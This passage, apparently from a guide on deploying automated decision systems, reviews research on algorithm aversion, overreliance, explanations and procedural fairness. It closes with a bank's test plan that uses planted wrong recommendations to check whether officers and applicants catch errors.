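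The worry about abuse is reasonable when people can benefit from an appeal they are bound to lose. Spammers could flood a platform with complaints, and debtors could appeal only to delay payment. Article 23 of the DSA addresses the spam by requiring platforms, after a warning, to suspend processing complaints from people who frequently file obviously unfounded ones. A deployer can also ask people to name the specific fact they dispute, and automatically pause the decision only for the first appeal.

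How long to pause a decision during an appeal depends on who bears the loss if the appeal fails. Waiting a few weeks to collect a debt costs an agency very little. Continuing to pay for home care costs more, and the agency may never recover the money. But losing the care could seriously harm the claimant, so the agency should keep paying and decide quickly. A bank that freezes an account on suspicion of fraud should leave the customer enough money for food and rent while it reviews the case.

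## Testing whether people trust a system for good reasons

Supporters of explanation and human control often argue that people lose trust in a system they can't understand or influence. Experiments mostly confirm the claim about influence, finding that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its output, even slightly. Explanations have a weaker and less predictable effect, and some reduce trust.

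A deployer should want people to accept the system's right outputs and reject its wrong ones. A safeguard that makes people accept more of both doesn't achieve this, and the added trust can harm people. Those whom Michigan's software wrongly accused of fraud, for example, would have been worse off if they had trusted it more.

### How researchers measure trust, reliance and fairness

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by watching what people do. In one common design, a person makes an estimate, sees the algorithm's advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight she gives the advice is

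weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a person first guesses 100, sees the algorithm's suggestion of 140 and settles on 120, the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. The score is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

People's opinions of advice can differ from how much they rely on it. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French regulator CNIL, describes an experiment in which Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave doctors diagnostic advice. People had written all of it, but the researchers told the doctors that some came from an AI system. The more expert doctors rated the supposed AI advice lower. But the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whichever label it carried, so a survey of their opinions would not have shown how much they relied on it.

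Researchers also use questionnaires to measure perceived fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) separates informational fairness (whether people think they received enough information), procedural fairness (what they think of the process) and overall fairness. A refused loan applicant could give the bank the top rating for information and still think the refusal was unfair.

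None of these scores shows whether the system deserved the trust. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See argued that people's trust should match what a system can do, which they called calibration. They also wanted trust to be specific. A driver with well-calibrated trust might follow a route planner on motorways but check the map before taking a dirt road it suggests.

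In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to explanations. They count justified mistrust as a good result because it helps people decide which tasks to do themselves.

### The four possible outcomes

Suppose loan officers at the invented bank check 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| | Officers accept | Officers reject |
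|---|---|---|
| 900 right recommendations | 720 | 180 (too little reliance) |
| 100 wrong recommendations | 60 (too much reliance) | 40 |

The officers accept 80% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. The gap of 20 percentage points measures how well they tell the two apart. The gap would be 100 points for a perfect officer and zero for one who accepted everything or decided by coin toss.

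Suppose the bank adds a confident explanation to every recommendation, and the officers start accepting 95% of both kinds. The gap between the two acceptance rates falls to zero, so their review no longer distinguishes one kind from the other. Yet total acceptance rises from 78% to 95%, which the bank could present as proof that explanations build trust.

The officers now handle 860 cases correctly, up from 760, because the system is usually right. They reject 135 fewer right recommendations but accept 35 more wrong ones, so the change does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 135 ÷ 35, or about 3.9, times as bad as rejecting a right one. A deployer should report the acceptance rates for both right and wrong recommendations, because a single figure for accuracy or trust doesn't show this trade-off.

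### Losing confidence after a mistake

A driver who picks a slow road herself will usually dismiss the mistake, but she may stop using a route planner that makes the same one. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses a similar example to introduce five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 361 people forecast how well business students had done on their course, using details from the students' applications. Before the forecasts that counted, some people saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the real results. Others made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

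People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Participants' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' results, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. People who saw both their own forecasts and the model's were among the least likely to bet on the model, although 83% of them had seen it do better.

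The confidence ratings suggest why. In the first experiment, people who had seen neither set of forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. People's confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after they had seen their own errors, which were larger than the model's, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

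Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm appreciation*. In six experiments, people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. The tasks included guessing a person's weight and forecasting a song's chart position. As Tse (2024) notes, Logg and her colleagues suggested that earlier signs of aversion might only reflect people's reluctance to take anyone's advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one of the 2015 experiments, 354 people chose between the model and another participant, and seeing the model err still put them off it. The results more likely differ because Logg's participants had mostly not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may favour an algorithm at first and then judge its errors harshly.

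Aversion to AI also seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations (*d* = −0.21). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging a human would be more favourable than one judging an AI about 56% of the time. The effect was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Robots provoked more resistance than plain algorithms.

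Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers 163 studies. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, but preferred humans (*d* = −0.50) if either condition was missing. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and estimating when an artist made a painting. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also list capability among the things that influence acceptance. Decisions about home care or child protection depend heavily on personal circumstances, so a public agency should expect more resistance than a sales department.

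Deployers can reduce the damage from visible mistakes by showing how accurate the system is compared with people. In forecasting experiments in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025), guidance on the accuracy of both could remove the effect of seeing individual results. For example, a bank could tell its officers that the model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and that officers working alone are wrong in 14. The bank would first need to measure both error rates on its own cases.

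### Letting people adjust the output

In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published a possible way to reduce algorithm aversion. The working-paper version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes experiments in which people chose between making their own forecasts and using a model's. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could change them within limits. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. The table shows the share of people who chose the model.

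| Task and total sample | No changes allowed | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles) |
| States' airline passengers, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks) |
| Students' test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |
| Hourly bicycle rentals, 280 people | 51% | 74% (each forecast by up to 50 bicycles) |

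This is one of the more reliable findings in the field, but the third row makes it less reassuring. The model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles, so people who could adjust them by only 2 had almost no chance of correcting a serious mistake. Yet they were about as willing to use the model as people who could adjust its forecasts by 10. Similarly, sham settings made people happier with a social media feed.

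The extra use improved people's forecasts because the model was better than they were. With a worse model, being able to make the same small adjustments might have led people to rely on a model they should have avoided, but these experiments did not test that. In the working paper's fourth experiment, with 818 people, those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and did not lose confidence in the model after it made mistakes. That is useful when the model is good, but someone using a faulty benefits formula ought to lose confidence in it.

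More freedom to change the model's forecasts did not always make people more accurate. In the airline task, people who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount often chose the model, but did no better on average than people who could not change any. In the bicycle experiment, the average error was 128 bicycles among people who could not adjust the model, 110 among those who could make limited changes and 100 among those with complete freedom. The model's average error was about 80, so most people would have done better by using its forecasts unchanged. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and all but one of them had seen its predictions.

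*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* confirms that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can alter its output by a few percent. Letting them influence the algorithm's design had only a limited effect. People may value correcting a particular answer more than having a say in the general rule. This is a reason for deployers to offer an override as well as settings, though only results on real cases can show whether the override helps.

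### Explanations that reassure and explanations that inform

Bohlen and colleagues also tested an explanation by showing half of their participants charts of how the time of day, weather and other factors affected the model's predictions. Among people who had to choose, 63.9% of those who saw the charts picked the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −11 to +18 percentage points, so the charts may have made people more likely to pick the model, less likely, or had no effect. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect the charts' small effect on forecasting errors.

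One field experiment suggests that the amount of explanation matters. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 learners on an online course who had marked one another's essays. Software adjusted each grade for markers who were harsh or inaccurate. Kizilcec randomly varied how much learners saw about this adjustment, then asked how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate they thought it was, and how much they trusted their peers to be fair. He averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

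| What the learner saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and a paragraph about the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| The paragraph, plus the original grades and how the software changed them | 3.89 | 2.77 |

The paragraph restored disappointed learners' trust, and the extra figures removed it again. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the groups averaged only 17 people. The paragraph closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners partly because satisfied learners reported less trust, though that fall could be chance.

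Many designers have concluded that they should explain a moderate amount. That may be right for learners who want reassurance, but it is risky for someone deciding whether to appeal. The explanatory paragraph in the experiment told people that the software corrected for bias, and named a statistical method that few of them could have checked. Only the original grades gave them evidence about their own case. People who also saw the figures rated their understanding lower than those who saw only the paragraph, so the figures may have confused them. But some may have found a good reason to doubt their grade. The experiment could not separate justified doubt from confusion because it did not establish which grades were right.

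Testing whether people trust a system for good reasons requires outputs known to be wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues report experiments in which 3,800 people used a model's predictions to estimate the prices of New York apartments. The researchers varied how many factors the model used and whether people could see how it combined them. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at anticipating its predictions, but no more likely to follow them when doing so would have helped. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

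This means a bank can't assume its officers will catch errors just because the formula is on the screen. Readable models can still help, because a lawyer or auditor with weeks to study a formula can find faults that a volunteer misses in a minute, as the experts in Idaho did.

Explanations can also leave people overconfident about how much they understand, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Mueller and colleagues point out that extra explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding of it. They recommend testing understanding directly, for instance by asking people why the system might fail. If officers can't name a type of case that the model handles badly, their trust in it has little basis, even if they found the explanation clear.

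### Having a say when the answer is no

Claimants and loan applicants don't choose whether to follow an algorithm, so researchers more often ask them whether it treated them fairly. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker found that people judge a decision partly by how the decision-maker reached it. People who can present evidence or challenge the result tend to see the decision as fairer, and a fair process can make even an unfavourable result acceptable. An agency therefore has a reason to hear even the claimants it eventually refuses.

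Letting people speak can make a process seem fairer to them even when they can't influence the result. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could give their views before the target was set, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late to change anything still thought the process fairer than those who had no say did, although those who spoke beforehand thought it fairest. A deployer that judges its appeals process by people's satisfaction could therefore get high ratings even if no one reads their comments.

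*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern for control in an experiment where 71 people in 23 groups used software to divide goods among themselves. Explaining the software's fairness rules did not make the result seem fairer. Showing how each person's preferences had led to the division made it seem fairer to some and less fair to others. Letting the group discuss and change the division consistently raised perceived fairness, because people could adapt the result to their circumstances and see why no division would suit everyone perfectly. They had real control over the result, so the higher ratings were probably deserved.

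The style of an explanation seems to matter less than designers might hope. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which people judged automated decisions with different styles of explanation. The style made a difference mainly when the same person saw several. When people saw only one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. A refused applicant normally gets one letter, so if a bank asks a focus group to compare four drafts, the group's favourite may work no better for customers than the others.

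Rasel and colleagues describe an experiment that compared five types of explanation, including similar past cases and the results of an audit. Explanations generally improved people's understanding, but judgments of fairness depended more on whether the decision was favourable. A deployer should therefore compare refused applicants only with other refused applicants. Otherwise, a month with more approvals could make a redesigned letter look successful.

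### Newer evidence from language models and workplaces

Language models make persuasive explanations easy to produce, and recent studies suggest that the older warnings apply to them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 308 people to answer questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources probably help because people can check them.

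In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers better. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal estimate of its certainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A deployer can do the same by having the system say "probably" only when its answers are right about as often as readers take that word to mean.

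Surveys give weaker evidence, but their results are consistent with people trusting what they use. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 university students. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for the others. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it a little less than those who didn't, 3.06 against 3.35. The survey can't show whether use creates trust or trust leads to use, or whether the students who said they understood more were better at spotting errors. Barot describes a study of psychiatric treatment decisions in which clinicians who knew more about machine learning followed a system's recommendations less often whether these were right or wrong, so they were more sceptical but no better at telling which recommendations to trust.

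Professionals doing realistic work also rely on wrong outputs. In a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants at Boston Consulting Group analysed a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of those working without the model reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used it and 60% of those who used it after some training. A short course therefore doesn't guarantee that people will judge a model's output well.

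A field experiment at a fashion company found that people can trust an opaque system more than a readable one. Timothy DeStefano, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decided how much stock to send to each shop. These employees accepted more recommendations from a complex algorithm than from a simple one they could understand. They overruled the simple one because they thought they could see what was wrong with it, often mistakenly. They accepted the complex one partly because they knew colleagues had helped to test it. The opaque algorithm deserved more trust because it performed better. But the employees relied on their colleagues' reputation, which would not have helped them notice if the algorithm had later gone wrong.

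People are also poor judges of how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. Afterwards they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower. Newer tools are much better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' misjudgment is still a good reason not to evaluate a system by asking its users.

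These studies confirm the older findings on explanation more clearly than those on aversion. Aversion seems to matter less now that people use AI every day. Better models could make excessive trust harder to avoid because, as with other automation, people who check a system that is rarely wrong get little practice at finding its mistakes.

### What most experiments leave out

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and a mistake cost them a few dollars at most. A caseworker may behave differently when she knows the family, has 40 other files to finish and has to answer for the decision. Barot notes that people tend to follow the system when they have very little time or fear blame for departing from it.

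Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more careful. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. Half of the volunteers had just watched the robot lose its way. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving by the door they had come in through.

Many affected people have no choice about using a system. An Uber driver who thinks the deactivation software is unfair may keep driving because she needs the money. High use in such cases is not evidence of trust. A deployer can learn more from what people do to avoid the system or protect themselves from its errors. They may wait for a staffed counter where one exists or keep screenshots in case of a dispute, and staff may check the results in a private spreadsheet.

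Trials also tend to be short, with participants often making about 20 forecasts in a single session. People who read explanations carefully on the first day may skip them by the third month.

### A test plan for a deployer

To test trust properly, a deployer has to compare people who have a safeguard with similar people who don't, using outputs it knows to be right or wrong. The invented bank could run this test as follows.

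1. **Set a baseline.** Assemble past applications for which experts agree on the right recommendation, and measure how often the system gets them right for each type of applicant. Have some officers decide the same cases without the system.
2. **Prepare two sets of test cases.** One contains right recommendations, and the other contains wrong ones of the kinds the system really makes. Add them to the ordinary queue with the precautions already described for planted cases.
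3. **Assign officers at random.** One group keeps the current system, and each of the others gets a single safeguard. A simple before-and-after comparison could mistake a new manager or a quiet month for the effect of the safeguard. Combinations can follow once the bank knows what each one does by itself.
4. **Record behaviour first.** For every test case, log whether the officer accepted the recommendation, what she changed, how long she took and whether her final decision was right. Ask about trust only at the end, because the questions could make her more suspicious.
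5. **Test understanding.** Show officers new cases and ask what the system will recommend, and where it is likely to be wrong.
6. **Repeat the test** after three months, after each major update and after any mistake that becomes widely known among the staff.

What counts as success differs for each safeguard.

| Safeguard added | With right outputs | With planted wrong outputs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
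| Explanation | Officers still accept them | Officers reject more of them | Acceptance of both rises together |
| Alternatives | People keep the first option when it is the best | People switch to a better option | Nearly everyone takes whatever comes first |
| Influence | Corrections leave good results intact | Reported errors stop recurring | People feel more in control but the outputs don't change |
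| Override | Officers leave them alone | Officers replace them with the right decision | Officers overrule both at the same rate |

Suppose the bank compares two kinds of explanation and gets these results.

| Group | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Gap | Average trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 4.5 |
| A fluent paragraph of reasons | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 5.3 |
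| The reasons beside the applicant's record | 88% | 35% | 53 points | 4.6 |

A survey alone would favour the paragraph. The planted errors show that the paragraph leads officers to accept more wrong recommendations. The record helps them find the mistakes, though it also leads them to reject a few more correct recommendations.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong acceptances from 60% to 45%, the bank needs about 170 planted errors in each group if every decision is independent. But one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each officer sees 10 planted errors and the correlation between her decisions is 0.1, the bank needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many, or about 323 planted errors and 33 officers per group. A bank with fewer officers can run the test for longer, but it will learn less from extra cases given to the same officers than from the same number given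 to additional officers.

Applicants need a separate test because they see a letter, not a queue of recommendations. The bank can pay volunteers to read refusal letters based on their own details. Half of the letters would contain one false entry, such as a missed payment that never happened. The bank should count how many people find the false entry and say they would dispute it, and how many say they would dispute a correct letter. It must tell the volunteers beforehand that the letters are part of a test and won't affect their credit.

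The bank can send real applicants different versions of the letter at random, as long as every version meets the legal minimum. It should then compare perceived fairness among refused applicants only, and check a random sample of the refusals to find out which were wrong. With a good letter, applicants who were rightly refused will be better able to accept the decision, and more of those who were wrongly refused will appeal. If both groups become equally content, the new letter is probably just more soothing, and the bank should go back to the earlier version.
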